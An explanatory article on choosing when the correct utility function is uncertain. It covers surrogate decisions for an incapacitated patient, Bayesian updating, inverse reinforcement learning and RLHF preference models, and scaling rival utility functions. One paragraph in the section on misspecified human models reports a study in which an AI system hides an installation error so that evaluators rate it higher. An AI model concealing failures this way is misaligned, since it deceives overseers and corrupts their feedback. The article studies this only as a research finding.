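# How to Decide When You Are Uncertain Which Utility Function Is Correct

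## What does it mean to be uncertain about a utility function?

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes that someone prefers. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when consequences are uncertain, ranks options by these numbers and has traditionally assumed that the decision-maker knows them, but often the decision-maker does not. A woman who has to choose a treatment for her unconscious husband may know what each treatment is likely to do to him but not how much discomfort he would accept for a longer life. People can be just as unsure about what they themselves want, or about which moral theory is right. In all these situations, more than one utility function might be correct. Each of these is called a candidate utility function, and the person whose preferences the decision ought to serve is called the principal. Evidence makes some candidates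 more probable than others, but the available evidence often leaves several candidates that disagree about what to do.

### What the numbers mean

For choices between sure things, only the order of the utilities matters, but order alone isn't enough to rank gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two fifty-fifty gambles. One leads to outcomes with utilities of 2 and 4, the other to outcomes with utilities of 0 and 5, so the averages are 3 and 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order of preference but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so it now ranks above the first.

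Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, solved this by reading the distances between outcomes off a person's attitude to gambles. Take a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Offer a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, and vary the chance of Cardiff until the traveller no longer cares which to take. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75, which is also the expected utility of the lottery:

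EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

Each p is the probability of an outcome O, and u(O) is its utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that some utility function represents a person's preferences in this way exactly when those preferences meet four conditions. The person can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If they like B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, they like C at least as much as A (transitivity). No outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it would spoil a gamble (continuity). Which of two lotteries they prefer doesn't depend on what the lotteries have in common (independence).

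The theorem does not fix the zero or the unit of the scale. If Amsterdam were given 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would get 4, and the new function would be 4u + 1. Any function a·u + b, where a is positive, represents the same preferences as u. Modellers therefore choose a and b by convention. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025), a paper on decisions under incomplete knowledge of someone's preferences, gives the lowest possible amount a utility of 0 and the highest a utility of 1.

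The convention is harmless for a single person with a known utility function, but it hides differences in how strongly people feel. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two travellers can agree about every lottery over the three cities even though one loves Cardiff and the other merely finds it the least bad of the three. The same problem arises with two candidates for one person's utility function, because neither contains information about how many of its units are worth one unit of the other.

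### Not knowing the facts and not knowing their value

Expected utility was designed to handle uncertainty about what will happen. A standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* takes from the philosopher Frank Jackson, involves a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. One drug will relieve it without quite curing it. Of two others, one would cure it completely and one would kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Suppose the partial cure has a utility of 90, the complete cure 100 and death −100. Each of the two uncertain drugs then has an expected utility of 0, against 90 for the safe one. Jill should prescribe the safe drug even though she is certain that one of the others is better. She knows how good each outcome would be and is uncertain only about which drug would cure the patient and which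 would be fatal.

Suppose instead that Jill knows exactly what two drugs do. One clears the skin but leaves the patient drowsy for a month; the other leaves a faint rash but causes no drowsiness. She doesn't know which he would mind more, and she can't find out by reading more of the medical literature. In *Types of uncertainty*, Bradley (2013) calls this ethical uncertainty, which means the agent cannot assign precise utilities to consequences. Bradley argues that converting it into ordinary uncertainty about the state of the world makes the uncertainty about the state more severe.

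Other researchers have made the conversion anyway. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska 2013) places a probability density over the possible values of a person's utility for an outcome, as one would for any other unknown quantity. The method learns that density from a database of partly completed preference interviews, assuming that the population falls into several groups whose members have broadly similar tastes. On real data from prenatal diagnosis, it gave robust estimates of a person's utilities from far fewer questions. Whether this counts against Bradley depends on whose values are in doubt. A patient's attitude to drowsiness is a fact about the patient, and it makes sense to assign it a probability. The conversion is harder to defend when the decision-maker has not yet formed the relevant values.

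### Whose preferences are in doubt

Uncertainty about another person's preferences is the most tractable case, because there is usually a fact about what that person prefers. Most US states tell surrogates for incapacitated patients to make the choice the patient would have made, a standard known as substituted judgment. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report on 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in hypothetical emergencies and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates may also overestimate how well they know the patient's wishes. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, found that more than 80% of 667 Swiss respondents aged 50 and over thought they knew their partner's end-of-life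 wishes rather well or very well, while the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 81% across questions.

Machines that act for people face the same task. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a scheme in which an AI system infers an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. The aim is to do better, by human standards, than humans would alone.

People hesitate over careers and children even when they have all the facts, which suggests that they can be uncertain about their own preferences. Some deny that this is possible, on the grounds that a person's preferences are whatever that person would choose. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, call this axiological uncertainty and credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with two explanations of it: the person has not had time to reconcile competing values, or no unique rate of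 exchange between those values exists. The first implies that there is a correct utility function to find, but under the second there may be none, so it could be a mistake to assign candidates probabilities of being correct. In the 1970s, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot assumed that there was one and modelled people as learning an unknown parameter of their own utility function, an approach known as adaptive utility.

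Even then, the candidates have to include the correct utility function. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who quarrel over a rare orange until they notice that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. Until then, both had failed to distinguish the seeds from the rind, and neither had been weighing rival utility functions.

Uncertainty about which moral theory is right concerns fundamental principles, not the facts to which they apply. For example, someone who could save five people by killing one might be evenly split between utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. In this case, an option's "utility" is how strong the reasons for it are according to a theory. The evidence for a theory consists of arguments and intuitions, for which there are no agreed likelihoods. Some philosophers, including Weatherson, Harman and Hedden, reply that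 such uncertainty does not affect what a person ought to do, because that depends on the true moral principles, whether or not the person believes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many others find this implausible, since people have to decide somehow and have only their uncertain beliefs to go on. The reply does not apply to someone who is unsure of a patient's wishes when choosing on the patient's behalf, because those wishes are a non-moral matter, and these philosophers all accept that beliefs about non-moral matters affect what one ought to do.

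### A patient who cannot speak

In the example used for all the arguments that follow, a proxy must choose between surgery, a drug and rest for a patient who cannot communicate. The proxy considers two candidate utility functions: u1, under which a long life matters most to the patient, and u2, under which comfort does.

| Option | u1 (long life) | u2 (comfort) |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery (A) | 10 | 0 |
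| Drug (B) | 8 | 2 |
| Rest (C) | 3 | 3 |

Each number is an expected utility, which already averages over the treatment's possible outcomes, so the only uncertainty left is which column is correct. The relative distances between the numbers in a column represent preferences over gambles. Under u1, the drug lies 5/7 of the way from rest up to surgery, so a patient with that utility function would be indifferent between the drug and a gamble with a 5/7 chance of surgery and a 2/7 chance of rest. Under u2, the order reverses, and the drug lies 2/3 of the way from surgery up to rest.

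The table also treats one unit of u1 as worth one unit of u2, which the patient's preferences alone could never establish. This assumption affects any rule that adds the columns together. Boutilier (2003), writing about software that makes decisions for its users, warned that averages over several possible utility functions depend on exactly how those functions are written down.

Before looking at any evidence about this patient, the proxy assigns each candidate a prior probability, here 0.5. Surveys of similar people are a natural source of priors, and how lopsided the answers are depends on the question. In Meier and colleagues' sample, 94.6% would forgo life-prolonging measures if incapacitated and unlikely to recover, but only 63.3% favoured resuscitation in their current state of health.

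Then the proxy remembers something. Years ago the patient agreed to a gruelling course of treatment for the sake of some extra time. The likelihood of this evidence is the probability that the patient would have made that choice if a given candidate were correct: 0.6 under u1 and 0.4 under u2. Neither is 0 or 1, because people who prize a long life sometimes refuse treatment and people who prize comfort sometimes accept it to please their families. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

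P(u1 | choice) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

The posterior is therefore 0.6 for u1 and 0.4 for u2.

One memory like this does not change the proxy's beliefs much, and several more might not either. Each time the patient chose the long-life option, the odds on u1 are multiplied by 1.5, and each time the patient chose the other option, they are divided by 1.5. A patient with u1 would on average choose the long-life option in six cases out of ten. Ten choices split this way give odds of 2.25 to 1 on u1, or a posterior of about 0.69. Some doubts would also remain however many choices the proxy remembered.

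Priors can also outweigh testimony. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Suppose we use 0.25 as the prior probability that a given patient would want to be kept alive in that state. If a surrogate who is right 68% of the time, whichever the patient prefers, says that this patient would, the posterior rises only to about 0.41, so the surrogate is still more likely to be wrong than right.

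### Two meanings of "ambiguity"

The proxy's posterior probabilities for the two candidates are 0.6 and 0.4. Surgery is better than the drug and the drug is better than rest under u1, and this order is reversed under u2. A comparison between two options is ambiguous when candidates with non-negligible posterior probability rank them in opposite ways, so every comparison in this example is ambiguous. Changing the zero or the unit of either column would not resolve the ambiguity, because it cannot change the order within a column. But a second drug that worked no better than the first and caused more nausea would be worse than the first under both candidates, so the proxy could discard it without knowing anything about the patient.

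Economists use "ambiguous" differently, to describe situations in which the probabilities are unknown. *Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill, 2018) gives the usual illustration, which involves two urns of black and white balls. One urn is exactly half black, and the mix in the other is unknown. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whether the winning colour is black or white. No single probability can justify both bets, because black and white would each have to be less likely than one half in the unknown urn. One response is to represent belief by a set of probabilities, for instance everything from 0.3 to 0.7.

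Hill's survey holds the utility function fixed throughout. Everyone agrees that winning the bet is better than losing it, so the urn is ambiguous only in the economists' sense. In the patient's case, by contrast, the proxy has exact probabilities but the candidate utility functions disagree. From here on, "ambiguity" means disagreement between candidates. A proxy who could say only that the probability of u1 is between 0.4 and 0.7 would have both problems.

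Some methods use no probabilities and work only with the feasible set, which contains every candidate consistent with the evidence. The decision-maker then doesn't have to invent a prior, but evidence can change the set only by ruling a candidate out. The remembered treatment is possible under both u1 and u2, so both stay in the feasible set, and what the proxy learned from that treatment is lost. A posterior keeps that information in its weights, but the weights are only as good as the prior and likelihoods used to compute them.

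### How ambiguity affects a choice

A proxy who averages each row of the table using the posterior ranks surgery first, while a proxy who looks only at the worst number in each row ranks rest first. Two proxies can therefore agree about every probability and every utility and still disagree about what to do, because they use different decision rules. Choosing a rule is harder when acting for someone else, because people also differ in how much risk they will bear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute about this between Buchak, who holds that the effects on a person should be evaluated by that person's own attitude to risk, and Bovens, who thinks it reasonable to be more cautious on another person's behalf than that person would be.

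Ambiguity can also leave some options unranked. Both rules above rank the three treatments, but a proxy might doubt that such a ranking exists and conclude that surgery is neither better than rest, nor worse, nor exactly as good. The proxy would then be giving up completeness, which many philosophers do not consider a requirement of rationality.

The proxy also may not have to decide today. Surgery is better under u1 and rest is better under u2, so a conversation with the patient's oldest friend could change the treatment. Whether to wait for it depends on how much the friend is likely to know and how the delay would affect the patient.

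## How much can choices and answers reveal about someone's preferences?

In the example, the proxy gave the remembered treatment a likelihood of 0.6 under u1 and 0.4 under u2. The proxy cannot get these numbers from a utility function alone. A utility function ranks the options, but people sometimes choose an option they like less, so the proxy also needs a model of how the patient's choices depend on the patient's preferences.

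### From choices to a posterior

The usual model makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its utility:

P(a) = exp(β·u(a)) / [exp(β·u(a)) + exp(β·u(b)) + …]

The number β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick any option, and as β grows they become almost certain to pick the best one. Economists call this the logit model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it from Daniel McFadden's work in 1974 to methods used to train chatbots. AI researchers call people who choose this way Boltzmann-rational. Most of their methods use a single fixed β, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets it vary with context to account for cognitive biases.

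Suppose the gruelling treatment was worth 2 units more to the patient than the gentler alternative under u1, and 2 units less under u2. With β = 0.2, the patient would accept it with probability of about 0.6 under u1 and 0.4 under u2, which are the proxy's figures. With β = 1, the probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12, and one memory would raise the posterior for u1 from 0.5 to 0.88. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how reliably the patient chooses.

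With only two options, the probability of choosing one depends on the difference between their utilities. This special case is the Bradley–Terry model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of chatbot responses, ask which is better, and use the Bradley–Terry model to fit a reward model to the answers. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that get high scores from the reward model.

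Choices made in sequence are harder to interpret because each one affects which options come next. Researchers describe them using a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy. The Bayesian version computes a posterior over reward functions, as the proxy did over u1 and u2. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) note in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that many methods report only the reward function that fits best, because computing the posterior is hard at scale. This saves computation but leaves out other candidates that fit nearly as well.

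People seem to make similar inferences about one another. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), participants repeatedly predicted how another player would choose between two ways of allocating payoffs. A model that updated a probability distribution over the other player's utility function after every choice fit these predictions better than non-Bayesian models did. It also outperformed more than 15,000 models that sorted people into types.

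The researchers drew the payoffs at random because repeatedly watching a player divide a fixed sum can't show whether the player is generous or dislikes inequality. Giving more to someone who has less also narrows the gap between them, so both motives lead to the same choices, however often the game is repeated.

### What unlimited data leave open

A utility function is only partially identifiable from a kind of data if even unlimited data of that kind would fit several candidates. Whether this matters depends on how the function will be used. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) group together reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. This grouping is the ambiguity of the data source. They also group together reward functions that would give the same result in the intended use,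 and this grouping is the use's tolerance for ambiguity. The data are good enough for that use if any two reward functions that produce the same data also give the same result.

Suppose the patient once ranked surgery first, the drug second and rest third, without error. This ranking rules out u2, but it fits u1 just as well as it fits a function v that puts the drug only just above rest. The last column of the table shows the value of entering a clinical trial that assigns patients to surgery or rest by coin toss.

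| Candidate | Surgery | Drug | Rest | Coin-toss trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 6.5 |
| v | 10 | 4 | 3 | 6.5 |

If all three treatments are available, the ambiguity doesn't matter, because surgery is best under both functions. But if the only way to get surgery is to enter the trial, the drug is better under u1 (8 against 6.5) and the trial is better under v (6.5 against 4). Hearing the patient repeat the ranking would not help the proxy choose between them.

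The proxy would learn more from a patient who sometimes made mistakes. With β = 0.2, a patient with u1 would choose surgery over the drug 60% of the time and the drug over rest 73% of the time. A patient with v would make those choices 77% and 55% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons with this kind of noise reveal the distances between options as well as their order, but they stress that this depends on the exact form of the noise. The proxy also has to know β, because doubling every utility and halving β would leave all the percentages unchanged. Choice frequencies therefore don't put rival utility functions on a common scale.

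Sequences of choices bring a further ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a whole family of reward functions that produce the same behaviour:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here s is the current situation, a the action, s′ the next situation and γ the rate at which the person discounts the future. The function h can be anything. The person gains its value on arriving in a situation and loses it on leaving, so it gives no plan an advantage.

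Ambiguity about someone's utilities can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Suppose a treatment leads to recovery or relapse with equal probability, and a proxy has seen only whether the patient chooses it. Those choices depend on the average utility of the two outcomes. Utilities of 10 for recovery and 0 for relapse average 5, but so do utilities of 4 for recovery and 6 for relapse, which absurdly rank relapse higher. At a better hospital, where 90% of patients recover, the averages would be 9 and 4.2, so the two pairs would give different answers about whether the treatment beats an alternative with a utility of 6. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a learner sees only how people act, and the consequences of those actions then change, the learned reward can be wrong by any amount wherever the consequences have changed. In this example, asking the patient to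 compare recovery with relapse would rule out the second pair.

Choices that involve risk can also reveal what rankings leave out. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat someone for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a person who is not having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a person who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)·c with treatment and q·(1 − c) without it, so the doctor should treat whenever q is at least c.

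If the tests were always conclusive, q would always be 0 or 1, and doctors with very different values of c would behave identically. Inconclusive tests reveal the difference. A doctor who treats at a probability of 0.3 but not at 0.2 must have a c between the two. The number of decisions needed to find c to within ε is proportional to 1/(p·ε), where p measures how common cases near the doctor's threshold are. Laidlaw and Russell show that, under certain conditions, an observer can still recover c exactly from doctors who ignore some of the evidence, but the observer must know the probabilities that the evidence supports. If a doctor overestimated the risk of heart attacks, an observer who did not allow for this error would think the doctor was unusually afraid of missing one.

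### Separating preferences from mistakes

So far, the learner has known roughly how the person's behaviour depends on their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner who lacks that knowledge. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. A learner who sees only behaviour has to infer both, and every reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

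Suppose the patient always turned down aggressive treatment. The patient may have valued comfort and chosen well, valued a long life but chosen badly every time, or had no preference and refused out of habit. Each explanation fits every refusal, so further refusals would not favour any of them. Watching the patient in many different situations would not necessarily help either.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour does not help identify their preferences. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. A few extra lines turn any program that generates the person's behaviour into a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is, paired with a reward function of zero. A few different lines yield a planner that maximises immediate reward,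 paired with a reward function that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. These empty explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image, in which the reward function has the opposite sign and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. The mirror image produces the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer.

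Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity favours the empty explanations also requires the sensible explanation to be longer, which they only conjecture. They support the conjecture by pointing out that a full account of human biases would contain a lot of detail, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple formula. These points are weaker evidence than they seem, because a complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. The mirror-image explanation, which reverses the signs, is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true. If reversing the signs adds three bits to the program, a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit favours the original by 8 to 1. No behaviour can change those odds, and they depend on the programming language rather than on the person.

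An assumption about people can break the tie, for example that they are usually better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone cannot establish them. The theorem does not make them arbitrary. Psychologists can measure errors where the goal is hardly in doubt, for instance by paying people to pick the longer of two lines. They can then apply their findings to cases where the goal is unclear. This assumes that the participants want the money, which few people would dispute.

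How many such assumptions a learner would need is an open question. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples of biases would be enough for an algorithm to make sense of psychology papers and novels, which contain far more information about what people want. In the pessimistic one, biases and preferences are too entangled for this to work. Armstrong gives the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. Formally, this bias is very close to a matter of taste.

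### Inferring biases together with preferences

One way to use such assumptions is to write particular biases into the model and estimate their strength from the data. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience that divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth slightly more than $100 in 30 days. People who discount this way plan to wait for the larger reward and then change their minds. Only some of them foresee this and avoid temptation.

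The researchers computed a joint posterior over a simulated person's utilities, beliefs, impatience and random error. In one test, the person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, but took a long detour on the way to the café that avoided passing a doughnut shop. The model gave a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café. A version without the impatience bias inferred a preference for doughnuts, in line with the visit counts, and could explain the detour only as random error.

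Of 50 people who saw the same three journeys, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error is 7 percentage points, so this result is consistent with an even split and only weakly supports the model's answer. The comparison also assumes that people are good at recognising temptation in others, which is a normative assumption, though a reasonable one in such a familiar setting.

### When the model of the person is wrong

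If an assumption about human error is wrong, more evidence can raise the posterior probability of the wrong utility function. Suppose u2 is correct, but the patient often agreed to harsh treatments to please the family and so chose the long-life option six times out of ten. The proxy doesn't know about this pressure and keeps using likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4. After a hundred choices in the same proportion, the odds on u1 are more than 3,000 to 1.

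Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that a wrong model of how a person chooses can harm inferences about their preferences more than the person's irrationality does. Bias sometimes improved the learner's inferences when it knew what kind of bias the simulated person had, but its inferences were much worse when it wrongly assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for the only reward within view, and the learner concludes that this reward cannot be much smaller than one further away.

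Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no model of human behaviour will be completely accurate, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred preferences. Hong and colleagues prove that the distortion can be enormous. For any set of observed choices from a continuous range of actions, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward function is far from the inferred one. However, their construction changes behaviour at precisely the observed actions, which real biases are unlikely to do.

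They also prove a more encouraging result, that the expected squared error in the reward function is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. This requires, roughly, that making something more rewarding never causes a person who already prefers it to stop preferring it. Small modelling errors also did not cause large reward errors in their experiments, which included data from people playing a spacecraft-landing game. Both theorems assume that a correct model would identify the reward function uniquely, so they do not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

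The learner can also be wrong about what the person knows. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that fails to install some software and hides the error message. An evaluator who sees no error may prefer this to a failure with a visible error. If the learner assumes that the evaluator saw everything, it will score hidden errors above visible ones. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs correctly sometimes removes the problem, but sometimes several reward functions still fit the evaluator's choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even methods that allow for human error generally assume that people behave the same way throughout. But a patient who is new to an illness may still be finding out which treatments are bearable.

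Choice data can reveal that some models are wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of choosing A over B plus the log odds of choosing B over C must equal the log odds of choosing A over C. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows how this equality fails when people examine some pairs more carefully than others. A near-even vote may then mean that two options are about equally good, or that an important difference between them is hard to notice.

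In Xing's example, A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B about 60% of the time, A over C about 60% of the time, and B over C about 88% of the time, because that difference is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair, yet the fitted model ranks B first because B wins the most comparisons in total. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, break the addition rule by more than chance would explain. Data that obey the rule could still be misleading, because if everyone consistently favored familiar formats, the log odds would add up perfectly and the scores would still be wrong.

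### One noisy person or several who disagree

Data from many people are often pooled without recording who gave each answer. The Bradley–Terry model then treats their disagreements as noise in one person's answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when the pairs are chosen at random, the fitted scores rank options by the average share of comparisons they win. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that ignores how much each person cares.

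Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for students from low-income families. Suppose these are 80% of users, and each loses 1 unit of utility from seeing the information, while each of the other 20% gains 10. If those units are comparable between people, users gain 1.2 units on average from seeing it. But they vote four to one against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also shows that the average reward of a mixed population cannot be learned from anonymous preferences, so more votes would not help.

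If the utility of each response varies around a mean, comparisons can't reveal the scale of the utilities, because multiplying all the means and spreads by the same number leaves every comparison unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds two questions about whether a single response exceeds each of two fixed standards. If utilities follow a bell curve, the answers determine the response's mean and spread. For example, if 84% of people rate a response above 0 and 50% rate it above 1, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.

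Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, separate three explanations for a fifty-fifty vote: everyone answers at random, half the people firmly prefer each option, or nobody has a preference but the survey forces them to pick. The researchers suggest asking the same people twice. If the population is firmly divided, two different people disagree half the time, but nobody changes their own answer. In the other two cases, people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, and letting them abstain distinguishes those two cases. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data. Real people might remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make random answers look like firm preferences.

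Hidden differences between people can also mislead the proxy. The figure of 0.6 might come from a survey in which 60% of people with u1 chose the long-life option. If each person chooses afresh every time, ten long-life choices in a row raise the odds on u1 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. But perhaps 60% of people with u1 always choose that option and the other 40% never do, with the proportions reversed for u2. Then the nine choices after the first add no information, and the odds stay at 1.5 to 1. A proxy who mistook these fixed differences between people for noise within each person would have a posterior of 0.98 for u1 when it should be 0.6.

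### Which doubts more data would remove

If each possible result is as likely under one candidate as under the other, more data of the same kind won't change the odds between them. This is true of u1 and v when the data are error-free rankings, and of a sensible explanation and its mirror image whatever the person does. One question about the coin-toss trial would distinguish u1 from v if the patient answered it reliably, but distinguishing the explanation from its mirror image requires an assumption about people.

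If the likelihoods do differ, and the model of the person is correct, enough independent observations will eventually favour the correct candidate, but this can take a very long time. Xing shows that the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two options is better is proportional to 1/(β²δ²), where δ is the difference in reward and β here measures how closely people attend to it. Halving their attention quadruples the number of comparisons. If they barely attend to the difference, helping them see it would be quicker than asking for more comparisons.

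The remaining doubt may not affect the decision. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites work showing that some predictions about behaviour in new circumstances are the same for every model that fits the data. When the doubt does matter, the proxy can look for a more informative question or guard against the worst candidate in the feasible set. If the proxy prefers to average over the candidates, further independent memories of the patient's choices should improve the weights on u1 and u2. But if all the evidence consists of error-free rankings, the relative weights of u1 and v will never change.

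## How can two rival utility functions be put on one scale?

A proxy who averages over the candidate utility functions gives each treatment an expected expected utility, which is the average of its expected utilities under u1 and u2, weighted by the posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With the numbers in the original table, surgery gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, the drug gets 5.6 and rest gets 3. But multiplying every number in the u2 column by five or ten changes which treatment scores highest, even though u2 still represents the same preferences.

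| Multiplier on u2 | Surgery | Drug | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **6** | 5.6 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | **8.8** | 7.8 |
| 10 | 6 | 12.8 | **13.8** |

Surgery has the highest average when the multiplier is below 1.5, the drug when it is between 1.5 and 7.5, and rest when it is above 7.5. The zero point of u2 does not affect the ranking, since adding 100 to every value in the u2 column raises all three averages by 40. The proxy therefore has to determine only the multiplier, but the patient's past choices contain no information about it.

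### Reference outcomes

*On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (Boutilier, 2003) uses the axioms of decision theory to examine when such averages lead to sensible decisions. Those axioms concern lotteries, so one approach is to express both candidates' utilities as chances in a lottery over the same two outcomes. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002), an earlier paper on software that asks users about their preferences, uses a scale of this kind. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0, and the user's attitude to gambles between them determines the utilities of the other outcomes, as it did for the traveller with three cities.

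Suppose a full recovery is the best outcome for the patient under both candidates and a painful death is the worst. The treatments might then be as good as these chances of a full recovery:

| Treatment | Under u1 | Under u2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Drug | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Rest | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Surgery is like a lottery in two stages. With probability 0.6 it is as good as a 0.80 chance of recovery, and with probability 0.4 it is as good as a 0.30 chance, so overall it is as good as a 0.60 chance. The drug is slightly better. One unit of u1 corresponds to 0.05 on this probability scale and one unit of u2 to 0.1, so u2 must be multiplied by 2 to match u1.

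This calculation assumes that a given chance of recovery is worth the same whichever candidate is correct. But the patient may have far more to gain from recovery if u1 is correct. Choices between gambles would not reveal this, just as they don't reveal how much the traveller loves Cardiff. In a footnote to the 2002 paper, Boutilier concedes that averaging needs "calibration assumptions" and suggests that readers who are uneasy about this think of utility as money.

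Money does provide a common scale. If the patient would pay $70,000 to have surgery instead of rest under u1, and $90,000 to have rest instead of surgery under u2, a unit is worth $10,000 under u1 and $30,000 under u2. The multiplier is 3 and the drug wins. But the proxy has to assume that a dollar matters equally under both candidates. Readers discussing Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* considered fixing the value of a dollar across moral theories. One of them objected that this could give absurd results for theories on which money hardly matters, and suggested using a small share of everything a person owns instead. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, raises a related complaint about policies that measure strength of preference by willingness to pay, which is that the rich can buy the policy they like because an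 extra dollar usually matters less to them.

### Other people and other moral theories

Economists met this problem long ago when they tried to add up the utilities of different people. Suppose Alice prefers coffee to tea and Bob prefers beer to vodka. If we have only their utility functions, it is meaningless to say that Alice's preference is twice as strong as Bob's. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) give this example in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* and point out that uncertainty about morality has the same structure. Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty call an option's utility according to a moral theory its choice-worthiness.

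A policy that halved average wellbeing and quadrupled the population would double total wellbeing, so it is right according to total utilitarianism and wrong according to average utilitarianism. Someone unsure which theory is true would need to know whether the loss on one theory is bigger than the gain on the other. John Broome and several other philosophers think such comparisons are rarely or never possible.

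In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) let the decision procedure depend on what can be compared. Averaging over theories requires comparing differences in choice-worthiness across them, but not absolute levels, for the same reason that the zero point of u2 made no difference.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish several purposes that a common scale could serve. It might describe how two theories really compare. It might deliberately depart from the real comparison, for instance to stop a theory with enormous stakes from dominating every decision. Or it might be a workable convention where no real comparison exists. The patient's case looks like the most promising one for a real comparison, because both candidate utility functions describe the same person, and it makes sense to ask how much that person stands to lose if the proxy gets it wrong.

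### Giving each candidate an equal say

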